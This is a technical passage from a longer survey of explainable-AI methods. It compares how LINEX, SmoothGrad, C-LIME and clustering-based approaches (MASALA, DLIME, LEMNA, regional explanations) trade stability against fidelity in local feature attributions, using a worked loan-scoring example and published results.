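With a large radius, ABLE gives applicants A and B almost the same coefficients, as a side effect of fitting one line to two edges. Other methods are designed to produce this agreement. Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues presented one of them, LINEX (Locally INvariant EXplanations), in *Locally Invariant Explanations* at NeurIPS 2023. They want to avoid contradictory advice, such as telling one loan applicant to increase their salary and a very similar one to decrease it. They therefore look for a single linear explanation whose features keep the same sign, and roughly the same importance, throughout the neighbourhood.

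### How LINEX combines several fits

LINEX fits a linear surrogate to several sets of samples, called environments. The idea comes from invariant risk minimisation, a principle for training models that looks for one predictor that is optimal on several data sets at once, in the hope that it will also work on new ones. With $k$ environments $E_1, \dots, E_k$, the procedure is:

1. Generate the environments around the input. In the main experiments, Dhurandhar and colleagues generated one neighbourhood and drew two random samples from it with replacement.
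2. Give each environment its own vector of coefficients $w_i$, starting at zero. The explanation is the sum $w = w_1 + \dots + w_k$.
3. Take one environment at a time, keep the other vectors fixed, and choose $w_i$ to minimise

$$\sum_{z \in E_i} \bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z\bigr)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|w\|_1 \le t, \qquad \|w_i\|_\infty \le \gamma.$$

4. Repeat until the vectors stop changing.

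The limit $t$ on the sum of the absolute coefficients keeps the explanation short, as in LIME. The cap $\gamma$ on each coefficient in $w_i$ makes LINEX give less weight to features whose effects differ between environments.

Dhurandhar and colleagues illustrate this with a function of two features, $x$ and $y$. The function rises gently with $y$. Along $x$, it is flat, then rises abruptly, then falls gradually. They explained a point near the end of the abrupt rise by fitting separately in a narrow environment (variance 0.5) and a wide one (variance 2). The coefficient of $x$ was −0.033 in the narrow environment and 0.084 in the wide one.

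Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.1. The narrow fit first sets the total for $x$ to −0.033. The wide fit would have to add 0.117 to raise the total to 0.084, but the cap limits it to 0.1. The narrow fit would then have to contribute −0.133 to return the total to −0.033, but the cap limits it to −0.1. Both contributions are now at the cap and cancel, so the total for $x$ is zero.

For $y$, the separate coefficients were 0.098 and 0.102. The wide fit's contribution rises gradually to 0.1 and the narrow fit's settles at −0.002, for a total of 0.098. LINEX actually returned 0 for $x$ and 0.093 for $y$, while a single fit to all the samples gave 0.029 and 0.095.

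In general, with two environments, a feature gets a coefficient of zero if its separate coefficients have opposite signs, and otherwise gets the one closer to zero. Dhurandhar and colleagues prove this for independent features and a $t$ large enough not to affect the result. They describe the procedure as a game between the environments that ends in a Nash equilibrium, where no environment can reduce its error by changing only its own coefficients.

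With more than two environments, a feature can keep a nonzero coefficient even if its separate coefficients differ in sign. When the number of environments is odd, the feature gets the median of its separate coefficients, so −0.03, 0.05 and 0.08 give 0.05. When the number is even, the rule for two environments applies to the two middle coefficients.

### The choice of environments

LINEX can only use differences between its environments. If two environments are sampled from the same neighbourhood, they differ only by chance. With enough points in each, they give the same coefficients, and LINEX returns what LIME would have returned. Used this way, LINEX mainly filters out resampling variance. In the example above, the narrow and wide environments gave different coefficients because of the shape of the function, not by chance.

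The loan model shows how much depends on this choice. The table assumes plenty of samples and an intercept in each fit.

| Environments | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples from one neighbourhood, width 0.1 | (0.76, 0.24) | (0.24, 0.76) |
| Widths 0.1 and 1 | (0.53, 0.24) | (0.24, 0.53) |
| Widths 0.02 and 1 | (0.53, 0.00) | (0.00, 0.53) |
| One centred on A and one on B, width 0.02 | (0.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 0.00) |

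Raising a margin never lowers the score, so no coefficient is negative and the rule about opposite signs never applies. Taking the smaller coefficient shrinks the attributions but leaves the rankings for A and B opposite. They agree only in the last row, where the explanation contains no information. That explanation is also misleading, because raising both margins by 0.05 would raise either applicant's score by 0.05.

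### One class between two regions of another

The supplement to the LINEX paper has an example in which class 1 occupies a band with class 0 on either side. The class depends only on the feature $x$, not on $y$. Dhurandhar and colleagues compare LIME at kernel widths of 1 and 2 for two points near the edges of the band and one deep inside class 0. Near the edges, LIME's coefficient for $x$ differs considerably between the two widths.

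They show this only in a drawing, but a simple version is easy to calculate. Let the model return 1 for $x$ between −1 and 1, and 0 elsewhere. If the samples form a bell curve around $x$ with standard deviation $s$, the surrogate's coefficient is

$$\frac{1}{s}\left[n\!\left(\frac{x+1}{s}\right) - n\!\left(\frac{x-1}{s}\right)\right],$$

where $n$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The left edge, where the output rises, contributes the positive term, and the right edge, where it falls, contributes the negative one.

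| Input | Width 1 | Width 2 | LINEX with both widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just outside the left edge, $x = -1.1$ | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Just outside the right edge, $x = 1.1$ | −0.35 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Deep inside class 0, $x = -6$ | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

At $x = -1.1$ and width 1, the left edge contributes 0.40 and the right edge −0.04. Doubling the width halves the left edge's contribution to 0.20, because the same rise is spread over a wider set of samples. It also brings in more samples from beyond the right edge, which changes that edge's contribution to −0.11.

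LINEX, with one environment for each width, reports the smaller coefficient. This is steadier in that the user gets one number instead of two, but the number still depends on the widths. With widths of 0.5 and 1, it would be 0.35. If both environments had the same width, LINEX's coefficient would change with that width, as LIME's does.

In this example $y$ always gets zero, so the feature ranking is clear everywhere except in the middle of the band, where the two edges cancel exactly and $x$ gets zero too. This happens at every width, so LINEX cannot correct it.

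### Stability and infidelity in the experiments

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested LINEX on five data sets, covering iris flowers, medical expenditure, clothing images (Fashion-MNIST), photographs (CIFAR10) and film reviews. They compared it with LIME and with Smoothed LIME, which averages LIME's coefficients over the environments that LINEX uses. They also compared it with MeLIME, which generates realistic neighbours. Each version of LINEX used the same kind of neighbours as the baseline it was compared with.

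The table gives four of their measures. Infidelity is the average error of the surrogate at the explained input. Neighbour error is the average error at that input when the surrogate comes from a neighbouring test input. Inconsistency is the average difference between the attributions of neighbouring test inputs. Sign agreement is 1 if every feature's attribution has the same sign across neighbours and 0 if the signs split evenly.

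| Data and neighbours | Method | Infidelity | Neighbour error | Inconsistency | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, random | LIME | 0.015 | 0.132 | 0.319 | 0.646 |
| | Smoothed LIME | 0.015 | 0.077 | 0.143 | 0.704 |
| | LINEX | 0.013 | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.802 |
| Medical expenditure, random | LIME | 0.158 | 0.214 | 0.005 | 0.981 |
| | Smoothed LIME | 0.158 | 0.214 | 0.005 | 0.974 |
| | LINEX | 0.130 | 0.164 | 0.003 | 0.979 |
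| Fashion-MNIST, realistic | MeLIME | 0.001 | 0.277 | 0.007 | 0.769 |
| | LINEX | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.002 | 0.780 |
| CIFAR10, realistic | MeLIME | 0.100 | 0.412 | 0.014 | 0.546 |
| | LINEX | 0.090 | 0.279 | 0.006 | 0.679 |
| Film reviews, realistic | MeLIME | 0.029 | 0.391 | 0.000 | 0.999 |
| | LINEX | 0.053 | 0.361 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

LINEX is usually more stable. On the iris data, its inconsistency is about a seventh of LIME's, though plain averaging achieves almost two thirds of that reduction. Any method that shrinks its coefficients scores better on inconsistency, and LINEX does so by design. Sign agreement is a fairer test because a zero coefficient is conventionally treated as having no sign, which lowers the score. LINEX still does clearly better on sign agreement for the iris and CIFAR10 data.

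Much of the iris improvement probably comes from less sampling noise. Each neighbourhood had only 10 samples for four features, so LIME's coefficients would have varied a lot between reruns. The theorem may not explain all of the improvement. With five environments, LINEX should return the median coefficient, but when Dhurandhar and colleagues changed Smoothed LIME to use the median, it did no better than with the mean. One possible reason is that the theorem requires uncorrelated features, and features in such small samples are far from uncorrelated.

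LINEX's main drawback appears in the Fashion-MNIST results, where its infidelity is 0.100, compared with 0.001 for MeLIME. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest that MeLIME overfits, since its advantage is much smaller when the surrogate has to predict the output for a neighbouring image. When they blanked out the pixels with the largest attributions, the network's predictions generally changed more for LINEX than for MeLIME, which supports their interpretation.

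But they also show six images that appear to be close to class boundaries, where the opposite happened. Blanking out the 15% of pixels that MeLIME ranked highest changed the predicted class of all six, for example from sneaker to sandal, while blanking out LINEX's top 15% changed none. They consider such cases rare and acknowledge that LINEX may ignore sensitive features near boundaries. Someone who wants to know what could change a borderline decision needs to see those features.

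LINEX needs no more model evaluations than LIME but takes about 2.5 times as long. In a trial with a fraud-detection model at a large financial institution, experts found that the attributions, especially their signs, made sense for 913 of 1,000 invoices. The paper gives no such count for LIME, so it is hard to tell how much of this result is due to LINEX.

### Averaging and its stability guarantee

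SmoothGrad (2017) averages the model's gradients at points sampled from a normal distribution around the input. C-LIME, a form of LIME for continuous features, samples points in the same way and fits a linear surrogate to the model's outputs, with all samples weighted equally and no limit on the number of features. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that the two explanations are identical with unlimited samples. The surrogate's coefficients are the covariances between the features and the output, divided by the variance of the samples. By Stein's lemma, these equal the average gradient when the samples are normally distributed.

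Their stability theorem states that for any two inputs,

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2 \le \frac{G}{2\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|_2.$$

Here $\phi$ is the explanation with unlimited samples, $G$ is the greatest length of the model's gradient anywhere, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the samples in each feature. Unlike the bounds for Shapley values, this bound does not include the number of features. It holds because the samples around two close inputs largely overlap, so the two averages share most of their gradients. A larger $\sigma$ increases the overlap.

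The constant seems to be too small by a factor of two. The proof treats the integral of the absolute difference between two probability densities as their total variation distance, which is only half that integral. With this corrected, the argument gives $G/\sigma$. (The proof of a lemma in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) leads to a slightly tighter limit of about $0.80\,G/\sigma$.) The loan model, where $G$ is 1, confirms that the published limit cannot be right:

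| $\sigma$ | Attribution for A | Ratio between A and B | Published limit | Corrected limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | (1.00, 0.00) | 10.0 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.1 | (0.76, 0.24) | 5.2 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | (0.53, 0.47) | 0.56 | 0.5 | 1 |

The correction does not change the theorem's main point, that the limit falls in proportion to $1/\sigma$. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) gives another limit for SmoothGrad, $2F/\sigma^2$, where $F$ bounds the absolute value of the model's output. This limit is useful for very steep models, for which $G$ is very large.

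Agarwal and colleagues tested SmoothGrad and C-LIME on small neural networks trained on simulated data and on data about company bankruptcies and online shopping. They compared each test input's explanation with those of ten neighbours at a noise level of 0.1 per feature, and computed the explanations from samples with $\sigma = 1$. As the number of samples grew, the largest difference between an input's explanation and those of its neighbours approached zero on average. SmoothGrad levelled off at about 200 samples, and C-LIME needed more. This setting favours both methods because the samples spread ten times as far as the noise that separates the neighbours.

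### What the average leaves out

A larger $\sigma$ makes the explanation less specific to the input, which is why A's debt margin gets 0.47 at $\sigma = 1$ though it has no effect on the score at A. The feature rankings for A and B stay opposite at every $\sigma$, because more than half of the samples always fall on the applicant's own side of the fold, so a larger $\sigma$ only reduces the difference between the two features.

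The bank could give both applicants the same attribution by averaging the gradient over a shared neighbourhood, such as a disc that contains both of them and is centred on the line $x_1 = x_2$. The gradient is (1, 0) in half the disc and (0, 1) in the other half, so the average is (0.5, 0.5). No applicant off that line has this gradient, and an applicant can't tell from the average which margin to improve. The attribution is more stable but less detailed, a trade-off that also applies when choosing the size of LIME's neighbourhood.

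The bank could instead make its decisions with a smoothed version of the model. The averaged gradient would then be the exact gradient of the model in use, but some decisions would change. With $\sigma = 0.1$, an applicant with both margins at 0.05 has a smoothed score of about −0.006, so the bank would refuse someone it now approves. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* smooths classifiers in a similar way, by averaging predictions over inputs with randomly removed features, and reports only a minor loss of accuracy from mild smoothing.

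### When one answer is enough

A cautious summary can still be what a user needs. Suppose A's margins are uncertain, perhaps because A's income and debts will change before the bank decides, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average gradient (0.76, 0.24) is then the expected benefit of a small improvement in each margin, whereas a user who relied on the exact gradient (1, 0) would wrongly conclude that reducing debt is pointless. The average gradient has this meaning only if $\sigma$ matches the actual uncertainty, and a user who accepts the software's default has no reason to think it does.

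The shared average, (0.5, 0.5), is also useful as general advice, for example in a single leaflet from the bank for all applicants near the fold. It correctly shows that both margins matter in this area. It also predicts the right gain for someone who raises both equally, which the (0, 0) from LINEX does not.

LINEX suits cases where overstating a feature's effect is worse than leaving it out. If a feature's coefficient is 0.2 in one environment and 0.6 in another, an adviser who promises a gain based on 0.2 is less likely to disappoint. A coefficient of zero is harder to interpret, because the feature may have no effect anywhere or strong effects in opposite directions. If the bank can send different letters to people on the two sides of the fold, it doesn't need a single compromise explanation, because (1, 0) is exact on one side and (0, 1) on the other.

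## Clustering the neighbourhood and explaining each group separately

To send different letters to people on the two sides of the fold, the bank has to know where the fold is. This is easy with two margins and a one-line formula, but not with a neural network and hundreds of features. Clustering methods try to find such divisions from samples and then explain each side by itself, where LINEX and SmoothGrad combine both sides in one explanation. The general procedure is:

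1. Draw samples around the input.
2. Query the classifier on every sample. If the grouping needs it, compute an attribution for every sample too.
3. Group the samples with a clustering algorithm. A common choice is k-means, which assigns each sample to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats until nothing changes.
4. Explain each group, either by fitting a surrogate to it or by averaging its attributions.
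5. Report all the explanations, the share of samples in each group, and the group that contains the input.

Suppose the bank draws samples uniformly from a disc of radius 0.2 around applicant A. About 72% of them have the gradient (1, 0) and 28% have (0, 1). Grouping the samples by gradient separates the two sides of the fold exactly. The bank can then tell A that only the income margin affects the score for about 72% of similar applicants, including A, and only the debt margin affects it for the other 28%. Applicant B gets the same two explanations, so the pair is stable, but the shares are swapped and B is in the debt-margin group.

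The shares depend on the radius of the disc as well as on the model. At a radius of 0.07, all the samples are on A's side of the fold, but at 0.4, only 61% are. The bank should therefore state the radius along with the shares.

### Grouping by position, class or attribution

Many clustering methods group samples by their feature values, which requires no attributions. When k-means splits a uniform disc into two groups, every straight cut through the centre is equally good, so the starting positions and sampling noise determine which one it returns. Grouping by predicted class doesn't find the fold either, because the bank approves everyone inside the disc.

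| Samples grouped by | Share of samples | Average gradient in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 72% and 28% | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Position, cut parallel to the fold | 50% and 50% | (1, 0) and (0.44, 0.56) |
| Position, cut at right angles to the fold | 50% and 50% | (0.72, 0.28) and (0.72, 0.28) |
| Predicted class | 100% | (0.72, 0.28) |

A is the centre of the disc, so the cut through the centre puts A on the border between two groups. It is then a matter of chance which group's explanation A gets.

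A larger disc, with a radius of 0.4, does contain both classes, and the bank refuses about 26% of the samples in it. But the gradient is (1, 0) for 57% of the approved samples and 73% of the refused ones, so both groups still mix the two sides of the fold. Grouping by class can show how refused applicants differ from approved ones, but not that the reason for the score changes within a class.

Grouping samples by attribution finds the fold only if the attributions jump there. Shapley values with the reference (1, 1) don't jump there but form one continuous cloud, which k-means would split near the middle, close to A, rather than at the fold. The survey *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction* (2023) describes clustering Shapley values around a specific sample as a possible remedy for unstable local explanations and says that researchers have not studied it enough. The loan example suggests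 that the result would depend heavily on the type of attribution.

### Choosing the number of groups

K-means returns as many groups as the user requests, whether or not the model behaves differently in them. For the plain sum $x_1 + x_2$, the rule without a bend, and the reference (1, 1), the Shapley values of the samples fill a disc around A's own values, (−0.8, −0.7). K-means with $k = 2$ cuts this disc in half. One such cut gives average attributions of (−0.86, −0.64) and (−0.74, −0.76). The bank would then tell A that income matters more for half of the similar applicants and debt for the other half, although both margins have a weight of 1 for everyone. An equally good cut at right angles to it gives (−0.86, −0.76) and (−0.74, −0.64), so income would matter more in both groups.

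Either cut reduces the average squared distance by 36%, so it would be misleading here to rely on a common sign of good clustering, that samples lie much closer to their group's average than to the overall average. The silhouette score compares a sample's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, so it requires at least two groups and doesn't help with this decision.

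A better test is whether the additional groups improve the surrogates. The bank can fit one surrogate to all the samples and another to each group, then compare their errors on new samples. For the plain sum, a single surrogate has no error, so a second group can't improve it. For the loan model, a single surrogate has a typical error of 0.029, and two surrogates divided at the fold have none. The test needs new samples because more groups almost always fit the old ones better. K-LIME, which *MeLIME* (2020) describes, divides a data set with k-means and chooses the number of clusters that gives its linear models the highest $R^2$. If the user computes $R^2$ on the data used to fit the models, this rule favours many small clusters.

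The bank also has to decide how much error it can tolerate. *ExplainReduce* (2025) selects a small set of local surrogates that together explain a required share of the data to within a tolerance. Applied to A's disc with a tolerance of 0.05, the surrogate $x_1$ alone covers about 82% of the samples, because its error stays within the tolerance just beyond the fold. The bank therefore needs only one explanation if the required share is 80%, but two if it is 90%.

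Another check is to compare the clusters with random ones. *VINE* (2019) groups data points by how the prediction responds to a feature, and describes each group with a rule from a decision tree. The paper also fitted trees to random clusters, to check that they were not just finding rules for noise. In the loan example, the rule "the income margin is smaller than the debt margin" describes the groups perfectly, and no rule that simple would describe a random division.

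*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) shows why it matters to compare clusters with those that arise by chance. It clustered the attributions of different models rather than of neighbouring inputs. The number of clusters did not distinguish the real models from two null populations, but the similarity of their attributions did. The cosine similarity exceeded 0.5 for every pair of real models, compared with 51% and 67% of pairs in the null populations. The number of clusters also depended on the attribution method, and SHAP gave more than LIME in 81 of 100 splits of the data. Clustering the models by their predicted probabilities did not recover the attribution clusters at all.

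The bank can also repeat the sampling and clustering to check whether the same groups appear. For the loan model, the division by gradient would appear at the fold every time, while the arbitrary cut for the plain sum could change direction from run to run. *Explainable cluster analysis* (2026) repeats its clustering on resampled data with random subsets of the features, then selects a consensus partition, the one with the smallest expected loss over the runs. This selection produces a partition even when the runs hardly agree, so the user also needs to know how much they agreed.

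### MASALA

Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *MASALA*, group training data by how the model's predictions respond to each feature. They object to a fixed kernel width because the best width differs from one input to another, and they want the method to find the right neighbourhood by itself. MASALA (model-agnostic surrogate explanations by locality adaptation) works as follows:

1. Take one feature at a time and consider the model's predictions as a function of that feature alone. For every training point, fit a weighted line to the points within a set distance.
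2. Compute the dissimilarity of every two points as the sum of three differences: in the coefficients of their lines, in their feature values, and in the number of points nearby. Scale each difference to between 0 and 1.
3. Cluster the points with k-medoids, starting from many evenly spaced medoids. Fit a line to each cluster, and try other points as medoids until the sum of the lines' errors stops falling.
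4. Separate clusters that overlap, and merge any that contain too few points or cover too little of the feature's range with a neighbour. Repeat the clustering with the new number of clusters until the number stays the same.
5. To explain an input, find its cluster in every feature. Select the training points that are in the same cluster as the input for all features, fit a linear surrogate to the model's predictions for them, and read its coefficients as the attribution.

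The user doesn't choose the number of clusters but still has to set the distance in the first step. Anwar and colleagues say the explanation is much less sensitive to this distance than LIME's is to its kernel width, because the weighted fits give closer points more influence.

The fourth step does not merge two clusters just because their lines have the same slope. The threshold for merging is the average distance between two points, which is 1/3 for a feature spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each cluster must then cover at least a third of the range, so up to three clusters can remain even if the model is linear. This does little harm in MASALA, since all the clusters of a linear model give the same coefficients. It would matter if the user saw the clusters and thought they showed differences in the model's behaviour.

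Clustering one feature at a time is a more serious limitation, because it can divide the inputs only into boxes, and the fold in the loan model runs diagonally. Suppose both margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first cut in either margin is then at 1/3 or higher, so A and B are in the same box. If the cuts are the same for both margins, the box is a square with half its area on each side of the fold, and the surrogate's coefficients are (0.5, 0.5). MASALA would thus give both applicants the compromise explanation that clustering is supposed to avoid. (The piecewise linear surrogate that Shrestha and colleagues use instead of separate groups also places its bends at values of single features, although it can combine them.)

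Anwar and colleagues tested MASALA on two data sets. PHM08 contains almost 46,000 records from 218 aircraft engines, and a gradient-boosting model predicts each engine's remaining useful life. MIDAS contains 19,138 hourly weather observations from Heathrow Airport, and a recurrent neural network predicts the air temperature. They compared MASALA with LIME and with CHILLI, a version of LIME that takes the distribution of the training data into account when it generates samples.

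They explained 20 random test inputs and averaged the results over five runs. In the table, consistency is 1 minus the typical variation in the attributions over ten reruns on the same input. The error is the absolute difference between the surrogate's output and the model's at the explained input. The paper calls this error fidelity, but lower values are better.

| Method and kernel width | PHM08: consistency | PHM08: error | MIDAS: consistency | MIDAS: error |
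|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 0.1 | 0.84 | 70.84 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| LIME, 0.5 | 0.63 | 70.84 | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| LIME, 1.0 | 0.73 | 66.95 | 0.94 | 4.66 |
| CHILLI, 0.01 | 0.97 | 67.21 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| CHILLI, 0.1 | 0.96 | 66.28 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| CHILLI, 1.0 | 0.89 | 60.53 | 0.97 | 1.09 |
| MASALA | 1.00 | 35.94 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

On the engine data, MASALA's error is 41% lower than the best competitor's, but still large given that the model's own typical error in predicting the engines' remaining life is 59.5. On the weather data, LIME and CHILLI have practically no error at their smallest widths, so the paper's general claim that MASALA is more faithful is true only of the engine data. Anwar and colleagues reply that a surrogate can easily match the model in a tiny area, and that LIME's attributions vary greatly between reruns there.

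Their reply also points to a weakness of the measure. A constant surrogate that always returns the prediction for the explained input has no error at that input, but its coefficients are all zero. A small error at one point is therefore weak evidence that the attributions are right.

MASALA is perfectly consistent by design, because it computes the clusters once and uses no random samples afterwards. This consistency shows that MASALA has no resampling variance, but none of the experiments measures whether two neighbouring inputs get similar attributions.

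Both data sets are regression tasks, so the model predicts a quantity and has no decision boundary. The paper introduces the problem with drawings of a binary classifier's boundary, but its experiments don't show how MASALA would work for classifiers. If the distance in the first step is too large, the fits might blur the narrow band around the boundary where a classifier's probability changes quickly. The merging rules might also remove the cluster that contains this band because it covers too little of the range.

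### DLIME and LEMNA

Like K-LIME, DLIME (deterministic LIME) clusters a data set rather than samples drawn around the input. Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, designed it for computer-aided diagnosis. They worried that doctors would lose trust in a system that explains the same prediction differently each time. DLIME replaces LIME's random samples with real patients:

1. Cluster the training data by the distance between their feature values. The algorithm starts with every patient as a separate cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters.
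2. Stop before the merge that would bridge the largest gap.
3. Find the training patient closest to the one to explain, and select that patient's cluster.
4. Fit a linear regression to the cluster and read its coefficients as the attribution.

The largest-gap rule gave two clusters for all three medical data sets in the experiments. Zafar and Khan attribute this to the data having two classes, but the number of classes doesn't determine how many different ways a model behaves. The rule also never returns a single cluster, because it always leaves out at least one merge.

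Splitting a data set into only two clusters makes the neighbourhoods very large. The published algorithm passes each patient's distance from the explained patient to the regression, but does not specify how the regression uses it. If the regression ignores these distances, all the patients in a data set share two explanations. In a small data set, a cluster can also contain too few patients for the regression. The hepatitis data contain 80 usable patients, 64 of them for training, so the smaller cluster has at most 32 patients for a regression on about 20 features.

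In *Deterministic Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Stable Explainability*, Zafar and Khan (2021) ran LIME and DLIME ten times on one random patient from each data set and compared the selected features by Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the Jaccard index. DLIME's distance was always 0, while LIME's was 9% to 18% for random forests and 39% to 58% for neural networks. As with MASALA, the zero only means that the method uses no random samples. Fixing LIME's random seed would give the same result, as Zafar and Khan acknowledge. Their better argument for using real data is that random samples can differ greatly from the model's training data.

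The 2021 paper also compared DLIME with versions that use k-means or the 50 nearest neighbours. DLIME or a variant with a tree-based surrogate did at least as well as the alternatives on ten of twelve data sets. K-means scored highest on one synthetic data set and LIME on another. The score was the cosine similarity between an explanation and the coefficients of a separate logistic regression trained on the same data. The models being explained were random forests and neural networks, so an explanation that correctly described nonlinear behaviour in one of them would score lower.

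Anwar and colleagues criticise DLIME because two patients can be close in most features and still be in areas where the model behaves differently. The loan example supports this criticism, since clustering by position need not separate A from B.

A mixture model groups samples according to how well a linear function predicts their outputs. *LEMNA* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2018) fits a mixture of $K$ linear components to samples generated by blanking out random features of the input. It alternates between assigning each sample to a component and refitting each component to its samples, until the components stop changing.

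With samples from A's disc and $K = 2$, the components can match the loan model exactly. One has coefficients (1, 0) and a weight of 0.72, and the other has (0, 1) and a weight of 0.28. A diagonal fold isn't a problem for the mixture, as it is for MASALA. But the mixture's weights are the same for every input, so they don't show which component applies to a new applicant. To find out, the bank would have to check which component predicts the applicant's score.

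LEMNA also limits the total difference between the coefficients of adjacent features,

$$\sum_{j=2}^{M} |\beta_{kj}-\beta_{k(j-1)}| \le S.$$

This helps in Guo and colleagues' security applications, such as a network that finds where functions begin in compiled code, because neighbouring bytes are often meaningful only together. In a loan table, however, the order of the columns is arbitrary. The coefficients (1, 0) differ by 1, so any $S$ below 1 would force LEMNA to give the debt margin a nonzero coefficient for A.

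For some functions in compiled code, LEMNA highlighted padding instructions that compilers are known to insert just before functions, which suggests that the network had learned a sensible rule. Guo and colleagues also report that LEMNA has much higher fidelity than existing methods. However, the user has to choose $K$, the number of mixture components. *Explaining Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses a Bayesian non-parametric mixture, which does not fix this number in advance, but uses it to approximate the model as a whole.

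LEMNA fits several linear functions around the input but reports only the one that best approximates the boundary there. For applicant A, it would find both (1, 0) and (0, 1) and discard the second. DLIME and MASALA likewise explain only the input's cluster. None of the three outputs any indication that another explanation applies nearby, so they all omit the last step of the general procedure.

Most methods that show several groups work on a whole data set. These include *Regional Explanations*, which averages importance scores within each cluster, and CohEx, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *GRANITE* (2026), CohEx clusters local explanations to minimise their squared distances from their cluster's average. A user could apply the same criterion to samples around one input. For the gradients in A's disc, using two groups instead of one would reduce the average squared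 distance from 0.40 to zero.

### Comparing a patient with several groups

In *The Dynamics of Explainability*, Pawar, O'Reilly and colleagues (2024) built a dashboard that shows clinicians several SHAP explanations of one prediction side by side. They demonstrated it with a support vector machine trained on 297 heart-disease records. Clinicians choose which patients SHAP uses as its reference. The default is the training data, and the other options include patients with the same predicted class as the explained patient, patients with the other class, and a balanced mixture.

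Their main example is a 41-year-old patient whom the model classifies as healthy with a probability of 0.72. The patient's number of major vessels, a feature from an advanced heart test, is 1. Changing it to 0 raises the probability to 0.90, and changing it to 2 reverses the classification. In the standard setting, the feature's positive attribution is hard to interpret because the average in the training data is also 1. Patients predicted to be in the other class have an average of 2. When they are the reference, the attribution is negative, which Pawar and colleagues find easier to connect with the change from 1 to 2.

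The feature rankings from the other settings had Kendall correlations of 0.67 to 0.69 with the standard ranking. If there were no ties, about one in six pairs of features was in the opposite order.

Pawar and colleagues also checked how often the three top-ranked features were enough to preserve the classification while the other features varied. They were enough for 46% of patients when the explanation used the standard reference, 60% when it used the balanced one, and 86% when it used patients of the other class, but only 6% when it used patients of the same class. This suggests that comparing a patient in the healthy class with people outside it better identifies what keeps the patient there.

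The dashboard groups patients by predicted class, so its explanations can differ even if the model is linear. For example, under the plain sum $x_1 + x_2$, A gets (−0.8, −0.7) when compared with approved applicants whose margins average (1, 1), so income ranks first. When compared with refused applicants whose margins average (−0.5, −1), A gets (0.7, 1.3), and debt ranks first. Both rankings are correct for their reference group, so the difference between them doesn't show that the model treats the groups differently. The dashboard helps by showing the average feature values of each reference group.

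All this evidence comes from one small data set and one model. Pawar and colleagues had not yet tested the dashboard with clinicians, so it is unknown whether several sets of SHAP values would help or confuse them.

### Instability at the borders between groups

Clustering creates borders between groups, and an input that crosses one moves to a different group. *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering* (2026) describes how a small change near a border between k-means clusters can lead to a qualitatively different explanation.

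The jump is harmless if the border coincides with a bend in the model. Applicants at (0.249, 0.251) and (0.251, 0.249) are on opposite sides of the bend, so a method that reports only the applicant's own group gives them (1, 0) and (0, 1). These explanations are as unstable as the gradient and as accurate. A method that reports both groups gives each applicant the same two explanations, with shares of about 50.5% and 49.5% that swap between the applicants, so the only abrupt change is in which group is marked as the applicant's own.

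A badly placed border between clusters can add instability that isn't in the model. Suppose the score is $x^2/2$ for a feature $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the gradient is $x$, which changes smoothly. If a method like DLIME divides the data at 0.5 and fits a line to each half, the slopes are 0.25 and 0.75. Inputs at 0.49 and 0.51 have gradients of 0.49 and 0.51, but their attributions differ by a factor of three. Rerunning the method wouldn't reveal this, because the clusters are the same every time.

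When a method draws new samples around each input, the groups can change from one input to the next. Suppose the bank leaves out groups with less than 5% of the samples. With a radius of 0.2, an applicant at (0.2, 0.42) gets two explanations, because 6% of the samples are beyond the fold. An applicant at (0.2, 0.44) has the same score and gradient but gets only one explanation, because only 3% of the samples are beyond the fold.

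One remedy is to avoid the borders between clusters. *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering* does this for counterfactuals, which are changed inputs that would belong to a different cluster, by searching only a shrunken version of the target cluster's region. A bank can't move existing applicants away from a border, but it can tell them how close they are to one.

Another remedy is to replace yes-or-no membership with a degree between 0 and 1, as fuzzy clustering and probabilistic mixtures do. If A's margins have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, A belongs to the income group with probability 0.76 and to the debt group with probability 0.24. These numbers change gradually as an applicant approaches the fold. The bank should report them next to the two explanations, because using them to average the explanations would only reproduce SmoothGrad's attribution.

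## Dividing the whole input space into regions with their own explanations

Clustering samples around each applicant gives the bank new groups every time. The bank could instead divide all possible inputs into regions once, in advance, and compute one attribution for everyone in each region, called a regional explanation.

In 2018, Lundberg, Erion and Lee described an early version of this approach, which computes SHAP values for a whole data set and then clusters them. The clusters show which cases have similar attributions, but each SHAP value still compares a case with the entire data set. *Regional Explanations*, which Amoukou and Brunel presented at NeurIPS 2025, argues that this comparison makes SHAP values a poor starting point for finding regions.

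### Credit for features that have no effect nearby

The argument rests on a function with a switch. Six independent features are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and

$$f(X) = \begin{cases} X_1 + X_2 & \text{if } X_6 \le 0,\\ X_3 + X_4 & \text{if } X_6 > 0.\end{cases}$$

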